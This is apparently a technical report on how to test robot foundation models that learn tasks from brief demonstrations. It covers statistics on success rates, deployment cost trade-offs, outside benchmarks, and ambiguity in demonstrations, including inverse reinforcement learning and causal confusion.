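Outsiders can partly get around secrecy about the training data by inventing a rule. Huang and colleagues suggest teaching a robot to sort objects into slots by size when its training included no such rule. The objects and movements are familiar, but the robot has to learn the rule from the examples. When the training data is private, a tester could choose an arbitrary rule that is unlikely to appear in it, such as putting short screws in the cup and long ones on the tray. The robot would need several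 examples to tell this rule from others, and GEN-1.5's 30-second window has room for only a few. To test a new movement instead, an outsider could build a latch that opens in an unusual way.

Outsiders can establish whether a robot follows demonstrations, because they need access only to the robot. But as Huang and colleagues point out, they can't be sure the task is new to the robot if the developer hasn't disclosed the pretraining data.

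### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose that a robot succeeds in k of n attempts, so that its observed success rate is p̂ = k/n. Its true rate, which it would approach over a very large number of attempts, may be higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range. If testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96:

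[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For six successes in ten attempts, the interval runs from 31% to 83%, so the robot could be failing most of the time or succeeding in more than four attempts out of five. For 59 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to between 49% and 68%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 attempts for conclusions about a single task.

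Generalist gives a standard deviation of 10 percentage points without explaining it. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) says this figure could describe either uncertainty from the limited number of attempts or variation between tasks.

If the 10 points are the uncertainty in the average, then √(0.59 × 0.41/n) = 0.10, so n, the total number of attempts, is about 24, or two or three per task. If they are the spread between the ten tasks, Generalist probably ran many more. Suppose the robot were equally good at every task. With ten attempts per task, chance alone would typically produce a spread of about 16 points, and a spread of 10 points or less would occur less than one time in ten. With 24 attempts per task, the typical spread would be 10 points.

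The spread between tasks seems the more natural reading, because Generalist describes its experiments as "across 10 diverse tasks". A 95% interval for the average on similar tasks would then run from about 52% to 66%, however many attempts the company made. The interval is this wide because there were only ten tasks, and it applies to tasks in general only if those ten were typical.

Similarly, a hundred attempts with one jar show only how well the robot opens that jar. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that for claims about unseen objects, the number of objects tested matters rather than the number of attempts. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that attempts may not be independent if they share a setup, an operator, or a continuous session.

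Comparing two success rates takes more attempts than measuring one. According to *Physical AI*, a tester needs about 356 attempts per model to distinguish a true rate of 60% from one of 70%. With that many attempts, the tester has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would have a 5% chance of reporting one if the true rates were equal.

The same calculation gives the number of attempts needed to establish that GEN-1.5's demonstrations help. If the robot succeeded 20% of the time without a demonstration, about 25 attempts with one and 25 without would be enough to distinguish that rate from 59%. If it succeeded 50% of the time without one, the test would need about 480 attempts of each kind.

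Testers can reduce this work by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. But if they apply an ordinary test after every attempt and stop at the first favourable result, that result is more likely to be due to luck. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a method that corrects for this and needed up to 70% fewer attempts than standard tests with a fixed number of attempts. It also found that testers could tell two models apart sooner if they scored partial progress, such as picking up the marker without getting it to the cup.

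Another option is to add simulated attempts, which cost much less. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to draw valid conclusions from a few real attempts combined with many simulated ones. That could be difficult with GEN-1.5, because its pretraining included no simulated data, so it may behave differently in a simulator.

### Long runs without a failure

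GEN-1's unbroken runs raise a slightly different question: how often could a robot fail and still produce a run like that? If it fails with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, it completes n attempts without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Run reported by Generalist | Upper bound on the failure rate |
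|---|---|
| 86 T-shirts folded | 3.4% |
| 200 boxes folded | 1.5% |
| 1,800 blocks packed | 0.17% |

So a robot that fails on about one T-shirt in 30 could still fold 86 without a recorded failure. The bounds also assume that every attempt without human intervention succeeded, but a badly folded shirt might not prompt anyone to intervene.

Reliability estimates based on Generalist's unbroken runs are valid only if the company decided in advance which attempts to count. A robot that fails 2% of the time has less than a 2% chance of completing 200 attempts chosen in advance without a failure. But if it makes 1,000 attempts, it has about a 27% chance of succeeding 200 times in a row at some point. Publishing only the best run could therefore make the robot look more reliable than it is. Generalist has not said how it chose its runs.

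The runs also look better than a 99% success rate would predict. If each task had a true failure rate of exactly 1%, the chance of completing 200 robot vacuums, 200 boxes and 100 phones without a failure would be less than 1%. The robots may have been more reliable than that, as Generalist's "99%+" suggests, or the company may have selected favorable runs.

A task taught in ten seconds needs as many test attempts to show that the robot is reliable as one taught in an hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes at least 299 attempts without a failure, and stopping early cannot reduce that minimum. A single failure raises the number to 473. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 attempts without a failure. At GEN-1's 12.1 seconds per box, 299 folds take at least an hour, as long as the robot data used to teach the task, and 2,995 take at least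 ten hours.

### Tests by outsiders

The main figures for GEN-1.5 all come from Generalist. Li Yuan noted in August that the company had not released a paper or enough training details for others to reproduce the model. As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a test of GEN-1.5.

Shared benchmarks for real robots now exist. *RoboArena* (2025) introduced a network of evaluators who compare robot models in pairs. Each evaluator chooses a task and runs two models one after the other in the same scene, without knowing which is which. Evaluators at seven institutions made 612 such comparisons.

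In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) expanded this approach to 5,699 comparisons. They ran the comparisons in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. They tested five specialised robot models and three general-purpose ones on four types of robot.

A company that chooses its own tasks can raise its success rate by picking easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues address this by estimating the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together:

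P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the difficulty of the task. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. A success rate of 59% means θ exceeds β by about 0.36, which could describe a strong model on hard tasks or a weak one on easy tasks. Running two models on the same task helps distinguish these cases, since the task is probably easy if both succeed and hard if both fail.

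Without training on the specific task, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories, such as stacking or opening and closing things. Across all models, the success rate was 30.7% on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest. These rates are well below GEN-1.5's 59%, but these robots received a written instruction rather than a demonstration, and the evaluators did not choose tasks to suit one model.

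Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned the five specialised models on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, then gave each model 25 attempts per task. π0.5 averaged a 93.6% success rate on a two-armed robot. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every attempt but never put a marker into a holder with the same robot arm. An average can hide differences this large, so Generalist's results would be more useful if it published the success rate for each task. Even 25 successes in 25 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 87%.

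None of the eight models came from Generalist. Nguyen and colleagues have pledged 10,000 hours of free testing to academic laboratories and partners. However, the benchmark currently gives robots either a written instruction or 100 demonstrations for fine-tuning, so it would need a new category to test GEN-1.5's most distinctive ability.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) uses a test format that could be adapted for GEN-1.5. Each general-purpose model practises a task five times with a simulated robot and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. For GEN-1.5, an outside tester could replace the practice with a single recorded demonstration and run the robot in each new scene with and without the demonstration.

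## Deciding how much teaching a deployment needs

Once a company knows how often a robot succeeds at a task, it has to decide whether to put the robot to work or teach it more. Generalist has published results for three amounts of teaching.

| | One demonstration | Five minutes of data | One hour of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GEN-1.5 | GEN-1.5 | GEN-1 |
| Task data | One recording of 3 to 12 seconds | About 50 demonstrations | Robot data, possibly with human recordings as well |
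| Training on the task | None | Ten gradient steps | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Typical tasks | Opening jars, handling zips | Opening jars, handling zips | Folding boxes, packing phones |
| Average success | 59% | 83% | 99% |
| Failures per 100 attempts | 41 | 17 | 1 |

The best choice depends mainly on how often the robot will do the job and how much each failure costs.

### From an hour to seconds

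Teaching time fell from an hour to 12 seconds between April and August 2026, but the tasks, the data and the success rates also changed, so these figures don't show that teaching became 300 times faster.

Generalist calls the GEN-1.5 test tasks "atomic", meaning single actions such as twisting off a lid. Folding a box takes several such actions in a row, and GEN-1 had to get all of them right for the attempt to count as a success.

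GEN-1 also had to learn from its hour of data how to control the robot's arms, whereas a GEN-1.5 prompt recorded with handheld grippers contains no information about the arms. Generalist didn't say in its announcement whether GEN-1.5's pretraining included robot data. If it did, GEN-1.5 had already learned some of what GEN-1 learned from its hour of data.

The difference in success rate matters most. No published result shows GEN-1.5 reaching 99% success after seconds of teaching, or after five minutes. Generalist presents a single demonstration as a fast way to reach a basic level of performance, which further work can refine "towards mastery". A company that needs 99% would probably have to collect more data after trying a prompt. Generalist predicted in April that its models would need less data for each task as they improved, so the company might need less than an hour of data. To find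 out, it could teach both models to fold the same box and measure how much data each needs to reach 99%.

Much of the cost has also moved into pretraining. Suppose Generalist paid people a hypothetical $20 for each of the half a million hours it had recorded by April. The recordings would have cost $10 million, or $100,000 per task if customers taught the model 100 tasks and $1,000 per task if they taught it 10,000. The computing for more than eight months of pretraining would be an additional cost. A customer who records one ten-second demonstration doesn't see these costs, but the price of using the model eventually has to cover them.

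OpenAI's robotics laboratory in San Francisco had about 100 data collectors working in three shifts at the start of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). If each of them recorded for 40 hours a week without a pause, they would need almost two and a half years to collect half a million hours of such data.

### What failures cost

Suppose that a robot makes 300 attempts an hour, which is about the pace of GEN-1's 12.1-second box folds with no time for fetching or stacking. Each time it fails, a person spends 30 seconds clearing the mess and finishing the box by hand. If p is the success rate, the person's time per hour of running is

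300 × (1 − p) × 30 seconds

This comes to 61.5 minutes at 59% success, 25.5 minutes at 83% and 1.5 minutes at 99%.

At a 59% success rate, the robot in this example creates more work than it saves. A person who folds as fast as the robot, at 12 seconds per box, could fold all 300 boxes in an hour, and helping the robot takes slightly longer than that. Since each failure takes 30 seconds of a person's time and folding a box by hand takes 12, the robot saves labour only if it fails less than 12/30, or 40%, of the time.

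Teaching with one demonstration saves about an hour compared with GEN-1's method, but the person then spends an extra 60 minutes on failures for every hour the robot runs, so the saving is gone after about one hour of running. Teaching with five minutes of data saves 55 minutes and adds 24 minutes of work per running hour, so the saving is gone after about 2.3 hours.

The same calculation works for other jobs if it counts attempts instead of hours:

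N = S / (c × (f₁ − f₂))

Here S is the teaching time saved by the quicker method, c is the time a person spends on each failure, and f₁ and f₂ are the failure rates of the quicker and slower methods. N is the number of attempts after which the quicker method's extra failures have used up the time saved. For one demonstration compared with an hour of data, N is 3,600 / (30 × 0.40), or 300 attempts. The robot's speed doesn't change N, because a slower robot only takes longer to reach it.

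Using one demonstration instead of five minutes of data saves less than five minutes of recording, and dealing with the extra failures cancels that saving after about 40 attempts. So in this example, a single demonstration takes the least human time for up to about 40 attempts, five minutes of data for about 40 to 690, and an hour of data for more than that. The table gives the total human time, in minutes, for recording the data and dealing with failures.

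| Attempts | One demonstration | Five minutes of data | One hour of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 7 | 60 |
| 300 | 62 | 31 | 62 |
| 3,000 | 615 | 260 | 75 |

These numbers depend on generous assumptions. They apply GEN-1.5's average success rates, which are uncertain, to a task it may do better or worse. They also assume a working speed, which Generalist has not published for GEN-1.5. Finally, they count an hour of data as an hour of labour, although someone also has to reset the scene between recordings, check the recordings and supervise the training. If this took one person an eight-hour day in total, a single demonstration would stay ahead of the hour of data for 2,400 attempts, or eight hours of running.

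Finally, the example assumes that the person can do something else until the robot fails. If the robot can't tell that it has failed, somebody has to watch it or inspect its work. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time would produce three bad boxes an hour, or 24 in an eight-hour shift, and without that check a customer might be the first to notice them.

### Rare jobs, cheap failures and retries

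A single demonstration makes most sense for a job that the robot will do only a few times. If a workshop needs 20 jars opened once, an hour of data is too much to record just to avoid eight failures. If the job comes back regularly, the workshop can save the fine-tuned weights and use them again. Opening 20 jars a week adds up to 1,040 attempts in a year, which is enough to justify recording the hour of data in the example, but only if the jars stay roughly the same.

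The consequences of a failure can matter even more than the number of attempts. If the robot drops a failed item into a bin and a person needs only three seconds to deal with it, the hour of data takes 3,000 attempts, instead of 300, to make up for the extra teaching time compared with one demonstration. If each failure jams a machine for five minutes, it takes only 30. A broken phone may cost more than all the teaching time, and in that case a company should compare money instead of minutes.

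Automatic retries leave fewer failures for a person to handle. With one independent retry after each failure, a robot with a 59% success rate would leave about 17% of the items to a person. It would then take about 760 items to make up for the hour of data collection. Retries slow the robot down, though, to about 213 items an hour in this example, because it makes 1.41 attempts per item on average.

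But if half of the robot's failures come from misreading the demonstration, it may never complete 20.5% of the items, however often it tries. Before relying on retries, an operator should count how many of a few dozen failures a second attempt fixed.

Reliability is more valuable in jobs with several steps. If each step succeeds or fails independently, a robot that completes each step 59% of the time will finish a two-step job about 35% of the time and a ten-step job about 0.5% of the time. At 83% per step, those rates rise to about 69% and 16%, and at 99% they rise to about 98% and 90%.

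These figures matter most when one failed step ruins the whole item. If a person can fix the step and let the robot continue, the time spent on fixes grows only in proportion to the number of steps. A ten-step job with 83% success per step would need 1.7 interventions on average, or 51 seconds of a person's time at 30 seconds each. That might be acceptable for a ten-minute job such as assembling a kit, but not for one that a person could finish in a minute.

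### The rest of a changeover

Teaching is only one part of a changeover. A factory that gives a robot a new job may also have to change its hardware, build fixtures, assess the safety of the new setup, test the robot and gradually bring it up to full speed.

A change of hardware can mean a different gripper or a whole new robot. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new machine in a few hours. For its GTC demonstration, Generalist took two days to set up GEN-0 on an unfamiliar robot, then about four more days after shipping the robot to California. None of these times include ordering, delivering or installing equipment at a customer's site.

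Fixtures hold a part still or put it in a known position. Robot foundation models could save the most by reducing the need for fixtures and feeders, which were a large part of the expense of older robots. If a model can pick up a bracket from anywhere in a bin, the factory doesn't need a feeder for brackets. That saving comes from the model's ability to handle misplaced parts, so it would be just as large if the demonstration took an hour. Generalist, Skild and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published what fixtures cost their customers or how long they take to build.

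The safety assessment examines how the robot could hurt someone or break something in its new job, and the law may require it. A robot that switches from moving cardboard to moving knives needs a new assessment even if it learned the second job in ten seconds. The three companies do not appear to have published how long this work takes either. A model that improvises could make the assessment harder, because the assessor cannot work from a fixed list of the arm's movements.

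Teaching is the part of a deployment with the most published figures. Skild considers one video for S1 equivalent to roughly 380 demonstrations, which NVIDIA estimates would take a person 50 to 100 hours to collect. That is 8 to 16 minutes per demonstration, which is plausible for tasks that last up to ten minutes and need resetting each time. S1 started its plant-potting task 11 minutes after the staff began recording a video. According to NVIDIA, most industrial robots need more data, retraining and validation for each new product or layout. A video prompt can remove the need for new data and retraining, but the robot still needs validation.

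That validation can easily take longer than the teaching, since confirming a failure rate below 1% takes at least an hour of box folding. If the robot fails too often and the operator records a better demonstration, the test has to start again, because the old results came from a robot with a different prompt.

The last part is ramp-up, in which the factory raises the robot's speed and reduces supervision as staff gain confidence in it. How long this takes is hard to tell from what the robot companies have published, but it probably depends on how often the robot fails in ways the tests did not reveal.

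The preparation for GTC gives a rough idea of how much total time a deployment can save through faster teaching. Suppose everything except teaching takes four eight-hour days, as the setup in California did, and a demonstration cuts the teaching time to almost nothing.

| Teaching time before | Whole changeover before | Whole changeover after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33 hours | 32 hours | 3% |
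| 8 hours | 40 hours | 32 hours | 20% |
| 75 hours | 107 hours | 32 hours | 70% |

Replacing 75 hours of teleoperation makes a large difference here, but going from an hour to a few seconds hardly matters. The percentage savings in a factory would probably be smaller, since the California setup was for a demonstration and didn't include a ramp-up or fixtures for a customer's production line.

This also limits the case for using a single demonstration on rare jobs. It isn't worth spending 32 hours preparing a robot to open 20 jars. A prompt saves a worthwhile share of the time only if the rest of the changeover is also short. That could be true for a robot that stays at one bench, keeps the same gripper and handles light, harmless objects, so that only the objects and the prompt change between jobs. A laboratory or a small repair shop might work this way. The owner could assess the whole range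 of jobs for safety once and accept that a person has to stand nearby.

### Robots at work in late 2026

Generalist gave its early access partners GEN-1 in April 2026 and said the model had made a broad range of tasks commercially viable. It has not named those partners in its announcements. As of November, Generalist was expanding access to GEN-1.5 through a waiting list, so companies can apply to try the seconds-long demonstrations. No public evidence yet shows how well the method works in a customer's factory.

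Skild has published more about its customers. NVIDIA reports that Skild reached annualised revenue of $100 million ten months after its first commercial deployment and built more than 60 deployment partnerships in that time, in areas such as manufacturing, logistics and food preparation. S1 had come out only the week before that report, so nearly all of this business must have come before Skild offered teaching from a single video.

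One of the partnerships is with Foxconn, which assembles NVIDIA's Blackwell computer systems. In NVIDIA's description, a two-armed robot installs a busbar (a metal bar that carries current) and a limit block, then fastens 16 screws. If each of these 18 actions succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would finish only about 83% of the systems without a mistake. To finish 99% without a mistake, it could fail at only about one action in 1,800. NVIDIA gives no success rate and doesn't say that the robot learned this job from a video. The work at Foxconn is good evidence that robot foundation models are getting into factories, but weak evidence about one-shot teaching.

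Google DeepMind introduced its newest robot model on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). The company reported that in a production-line trial with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets from bins and put them into containers with a 96% success rate. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) places the trial at plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. One model tracked the overall workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

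It is a proof of concept, not regular production. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) pointed out that Google did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials the robots made or how fast the line ran. So the 96% could be 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000. The robots had to pick the brackets in the order the line would use them, and it isn't clear whether an attempt was one bracket or a full set. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket and a set has ten, about a third of the sets would contain a mistake.

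Under the assumptions of the box example, a robot that succeeds 96% of the time would need six minutes of a person's time per running hour. But a mistake on a car line could easily take more than 30 seconds to fix. If a missing bracket took five minutes to sort out, 12 failures an hour would again keep one person busy full time. Mercedes-Benz would need to know how long a failure takes to fix, as well as the success rate, before deciding whether to use the robots.

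Gasgoo also reports that Google DeepMind tested the new model on more than 200 tasks and that success rates rose by between 30% and 100% compared with earlier models. If these are relative increases, a 100% rise means the rate doubled, so the earlier model must have failed at least half the time on some tasks. Progress is fast, but a model with such gaps between tasks needs testing on the customer's exact job. For now, only Google's robotics partners can use the new model.

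### Does a factory's own data still matter?

If general models keep improving, companies may eventually have little reason to record data in each factory. OpenAI seems to be betting on something like this. In November 2026 it disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research organisation (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, Fortune). At the start of the year, OpenAI's researchers had expected to make progress in robotics by building on Sora, its video-generation model, but they then found that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly.

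Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably regards robotics as "no longer a special problem" but as one more use of general intelligence, like coding or legal work.

The decision is weaker evidence for this view than it may seem, because OpenAI also had financial reasons. Shao writes that the company reportedly lost $10.9 billion from operations in its latest quarter and was cutting back on side projects before a possible share listing. OpenAI also hasn't left robotics. A spokesperson described the change as a way to speed up the work, and one of its engineers said 15 robotics jobs were still open, according to 钟 (2026), in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*.

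An NVIDIA study provides more direct support. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that an agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time on a simulated benchmark, while the specialised robot models on the same leaderboard reached 51.0%. The agent used a setup with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Without that setup, it succeeded 66.3% of the time (宋, 2026, *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*), so the setup accounts for only part of the lead. But a simulator has no worn grippers or greasy parts, the sort of thing that data from a particular factory would contain.

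Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, disagrees that general data will be enough. According to O'Shei, a blogger who broadly agrees with him, Tedrake replied that robotics companies working on factory floors gather physical data about each site that general datasets cannot reproduce. O'Shei adds that a large model in a distant data centre responds with a delay and depends on a network connection, which he considers unacceptable for controlling machines in a factory. That problem comes from where the model runs, so a smaller model on the robot could solve it without any data from the site.

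钟 likewise expects OpenAI's move to benefit companies with real sites, ongoing deployments and accumulated data, because investors may become more doubtful about companies that sell only a robot "brain". 宋 reports that people in the industry don't think GPT models can replace models built for robots. Many of them, like OpenAI, have a commercial interest in being right.

Separating data about a task from data about a site resolves part of the disagreement. The evidence that task data helps is strong. GEN-1.5's average rose from 59% to 83% with five minutes of task data, and in the RoboColosseum tests, robot models that had mostly failed without task training did much better after 100 demonstrations per task. But there are signs that a model can learn a task in one place and do it in another. Generalist often records a partner's task in its own offices, and its GTC robot worked in an exhibition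 hall without any data from there.

There is less evidence on whether a model also needs data from the site itself. Site data seems most likely to help with rare problems that nobody would think to reproduce in an office, such as afternoon glare from a skylight or a supplier's slightly stickier tape. These problems matter less than others for a robot with 59% success, but they may cause most of the failures of a robot with 99% success. Site data could therefore become more important as general models improve, at least for jobs that need very few failures.

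To test this, a company could fine-tune one copy of a model on an hour of data from its offices and another on an hour from the customer's factory, then run both in the factory on the same parts. If both failed equally often, Tedrake's argument would be much weaker for that job. The company would have to repeat the test after a few months, because parts, lighting and equipment change.

Factories will produce such data whether or not a model needs it for training, since each test attempt and intervention creates a recording. NVIDIA writes that Skild uses experience from its deployments to improve its general model where customer agreements permit. A factory that agrees may get a better robot, but its recordings could also make the same job easier to teach at a competitor's plant.

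## Finding out what a demonstration leaves unclear

A robot can follow a demonstration, succeed in every test, and still do something its teacher did not want, because one recording usually fits several intentions. The mistake may appear only later, when the objects or their positions change.

### A block and a bowl

Suppose a red block stands on the left of a table and a blue block on the right, and the teacher puts the red block into a bowl. The teacher may want the robot to move:

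- this particular block
- any red block
- whichever block is on the left
- any block at all

All four rules allow the same action here, so a robot that learned the wrong rule could still pass a test in this scene. To show which rule is intended, the teacher has to change the scene and demonstrate again. The table gives a useful second demonstration for each intention.

| What the teacher wants moved | Second scene | Block the teacher moves | Rules that still fit |
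|---|---|---|---|
| Any block | A blue block alone on the right | The blue one | Any block |
| Any red block | A different red block on the right, a blue one on the left | The red one | Any red block; any block |
| The block on the left | The original red block on the right, a blue one on the left | The blue one | The block on the left; any block |
| This particular block | The original on the right, a different red block on the left | The original | This block; any red block; any block |

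A teacher who would accept any block could have made all of these choices, so "any block" fits every row. More demonstrations can make that rule unlikely but can't exclude it. If the teacher chose at random between a red and a blue block each time, the chance of choosing red five times in a row would be (1/2)⁵, about 3%. But five recordings of five seconds each would take up 25 of the 30 seconds in GEN-1.5's context window. The words "only red blocks" would settle the question of colour in two seconds, if the model followed them.

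### Inferring goals from behaviour

Researchers often write a goal as a reward function R(s), which gives each situation s a score. In inverse reinforcement learning, they assume that the demonstrator acts to collect a high total score, and try to work out R from the recordings. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* pointed out that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

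*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives several reasons for this. If every situation has the same score, all behaviour is equally good, including whatever the teacher did. Doubling every score does not change any decision. Two truly different goals may also call for the same action in the recorded scene, as with the red block, and recording that scene a hundred times would not show which goal the teacher had.

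Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a learner often doesn't need to find the exact reward function, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome. In a workshop with only red blocks, for example, it doesn't matter whether the robot learned "any block" or "any red block".

Where the difference does matter, a teacher can look for the fewest demonstrations that settle it. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) treats this as a set cover problem. Each demonstration rules out some of the wrong goals, and the teacher wants the smallest set that rules out all of them. A computer can find a good approximate answer efficiently, but only if someone has first described the possible goals.

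A robot can also copy the right actions for the wrong reason, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from recordings that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the driver's braking accurately from the light, but on the road it brakes only if the light is already on. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from other cues, such as a pedestrian in front of the car, and drives better.

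The extra information improved the predictions but made the driving worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a similar result from a driving simulator, where a network given the car's past positions was better than one without them at predicting recordings it hadn't been trained on, but had about twice as many collisions. A low prediction error on recordings therefore doesn't show that a robot has learned the right cause. A scene with n features that might explain an action has 2ⁿ possible combinations of causes, or 1,024 for ten features.

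The misleading feature could be another object on the workbench. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to make coffee while a bowl always sits next to the cup. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, and reach for the wrong place when somebody moves the bowl. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as a persistent risk. Researchers have mostly found a separate fix for each case, and the general remedy of repeatedly asking an expert takes a lot of the expert's time.

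### What a successful demonstration cannot show

A recording of a successful attempt contains no examples of what to avoid. If a glass stands beside the bowl and the teacher's hand never touches it, the robot cannot tell whether the teacher was protecting the glass or had no reason to go near it.

A video also doesn't show how hard the teacher pressed. Huang and colleagues point out that a connector can appear to be in place even when the contact force is unsuitable. A force sensor would help, but a single recording gives only one force that worked. If the teacher pressed a lid with 10 newtons, the recording wouldn't show whether 30 would crack it.

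A demonstration can also leave unclear when the robot should stop. If the recording ends after the teacher puts one block into the bowl, the job may be finished, or the teacher may have thought one example was enough. Pauses are ambiguous as well. Huang and colleagues give the example of a pause that lets adhesive set. The robot must keep that pause, but it could shorten one in which the teacher was only hesitating. Guessing wrong is worse when the robot cannot undo the step. It can usually repeat a failed insertion, but repeating a dose in a laboratory could ruin the sample.

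### When improvisation helps and when it is a fault

A robot that fills these gaps on its own may do something useful or something its owner would have forbidden. In April 2026, Generalist described GEN-1's unplanned actions as "at times a liability" and said that success in robotics is "ultimately user-defined". It added that what a robot should not do may matter even more than what it must do. GEN-1's unplanned actions included shaking a bag to settle an object inside it and reaching for falling objects. A fast reach for a falling phone could save the phone, but it could also injure a person trying to catch it.

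GEN-1.5's improvisations can be judged only against what the operator wanted. The table gives invented circumstances for each.

| What the robot did | When it helps | When it would be a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Swept a block into a bowl with a banana instead of a brush | The brush is missing and nobody wants the banana | The banana is someone's lunch, or the bowl must stay free of food |
| Lifted the block with a dustpan and tipped it into the bowl | The block is sturdy and any method will do | The object is fragile, or the dustpan is dirty |
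| Removed paper that covered the bowl | The paper landed there by accident | The paper keeps dust out, or marks the bowl as off limits |
| Sorted blocks by colour or category without being asked | The owner wants a tidy table | Someone laid the blocks out in order for the next job |

These behaviours all came from models that Generalist had lightly fine-tuned, not from robots working from a single prompt. The company says that prompted robots can also improvise, but it has not published comparable cases. It also has not reported how often any of the behaviours occurred, so an operator cannot tell whether to expect unrequested sorting once a day or once a month.

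Other improvisations change the method but keep the goal. When a Lego brick stuck to the robot's fingertips, the robot pulled it off with its other hand. It also sometimes turned a jar lid with two hands, although the people in the recordings had used one. Most operators would welcome both changes, unless the robot was supposed to be holding something with its second hand.

Skild's S1 can improve on a flawed demonstration. In one recording, the demonstrator let go of an egg too early and made a mess, but S1 did the same step with a controlled motion. In another, the demonstrator filled a glass with juice, but S1 found a glass that was already nearly full and only topped it off. Skild AI concludes that S1 treats a demonstration as a goal rather than a path to copy. Most people would want that when a robot handles eggs, but it would spoil a laboratory test that drops parts on purpose to measure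 their strength if the robot set each part down gently instead. Skild has published the egg and juice recordings as examples, without success rates.

### Contrasting demonstrations

A teacher can often choose a demonstration that fits only the intended goal. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) tested this with simulated teachers. A red block started close to a green one, with a blue block further away. One goal was to put blue close to red, and the other was to put all three together. An ordinary teacher moved blue next to red for either goal. A teacher trained to make its goal recognisable moved red to blue for the first goal, and put blue close to both other blocks for the second.

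When each teacher tried to infer the goals from its own demonstrations, the ordinary teacher was right 83.4% of the time and the other teacher 95.6%. Similarly, human tutors often exaggerate the crucial parts of a task, according to *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022).

But people are much worse at guessing which detail made a robot fail. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) asked five people to pick out the relevant features after watching a simulated robot fail, and none did better than chance. The researchers then developed a way to find the detail automatically. Suppose a robot trained on ceramic mugs crashes while fetching a glass one. The user demonstrates the task once. The computer changes one feature of the scene at a time until the robot's own actions match the demonstration, as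 they might when the mug becomes ceramic. The user sees the failed and successful versions and says whether the material should matter. If it shouldn't, the computer makes copies of the demonstration with mugs of other materials and fine-tunes the robot on them.

In a study with 20 people, these contrasts made users significantly better at identifying what had gone wrong. Users also rejected 79% of the wrong generalisations they were shown, such as treating colour as irrelevant when the goal was specifically a blue object, but approved the rest. The method also needs a list of features that might matter and software that can edit them, which is easier in a simulator than on a cluttered workbench.

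### Adding words

A demonstration and a verbal instruction can each clarify what the other leaves unclear. In *Masked IRL*, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. The user guides the arm around the laptop and says "Stay away". The words don't name an object, and the curved path alone could mean several things. Together they suggest that the robot should stay away from the laptop.

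To make this inference, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, had one language model compare the demonstrated path with the shortest one and spell out the instruction. A second language model then marked which of the 19 numbers describing the scene mattered. During training, the researchers penalised the robot's reward function r for responding to the others:

penalty = Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s^(j)) − r(s)|

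Here m_j is 1 if number j matters and 0 if not, and s^(j) is the situation s after a random change to that number. If only the laptop and the robot's hand matter, any change in the score when the person moves adds to the penalty.

The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier method that also used language. It interpreted vague instructions correctly only 76.4% of the time, even with just three objects to choose from. The researchers used GPT-5 to interpret the instructions, so a newer model might do better.

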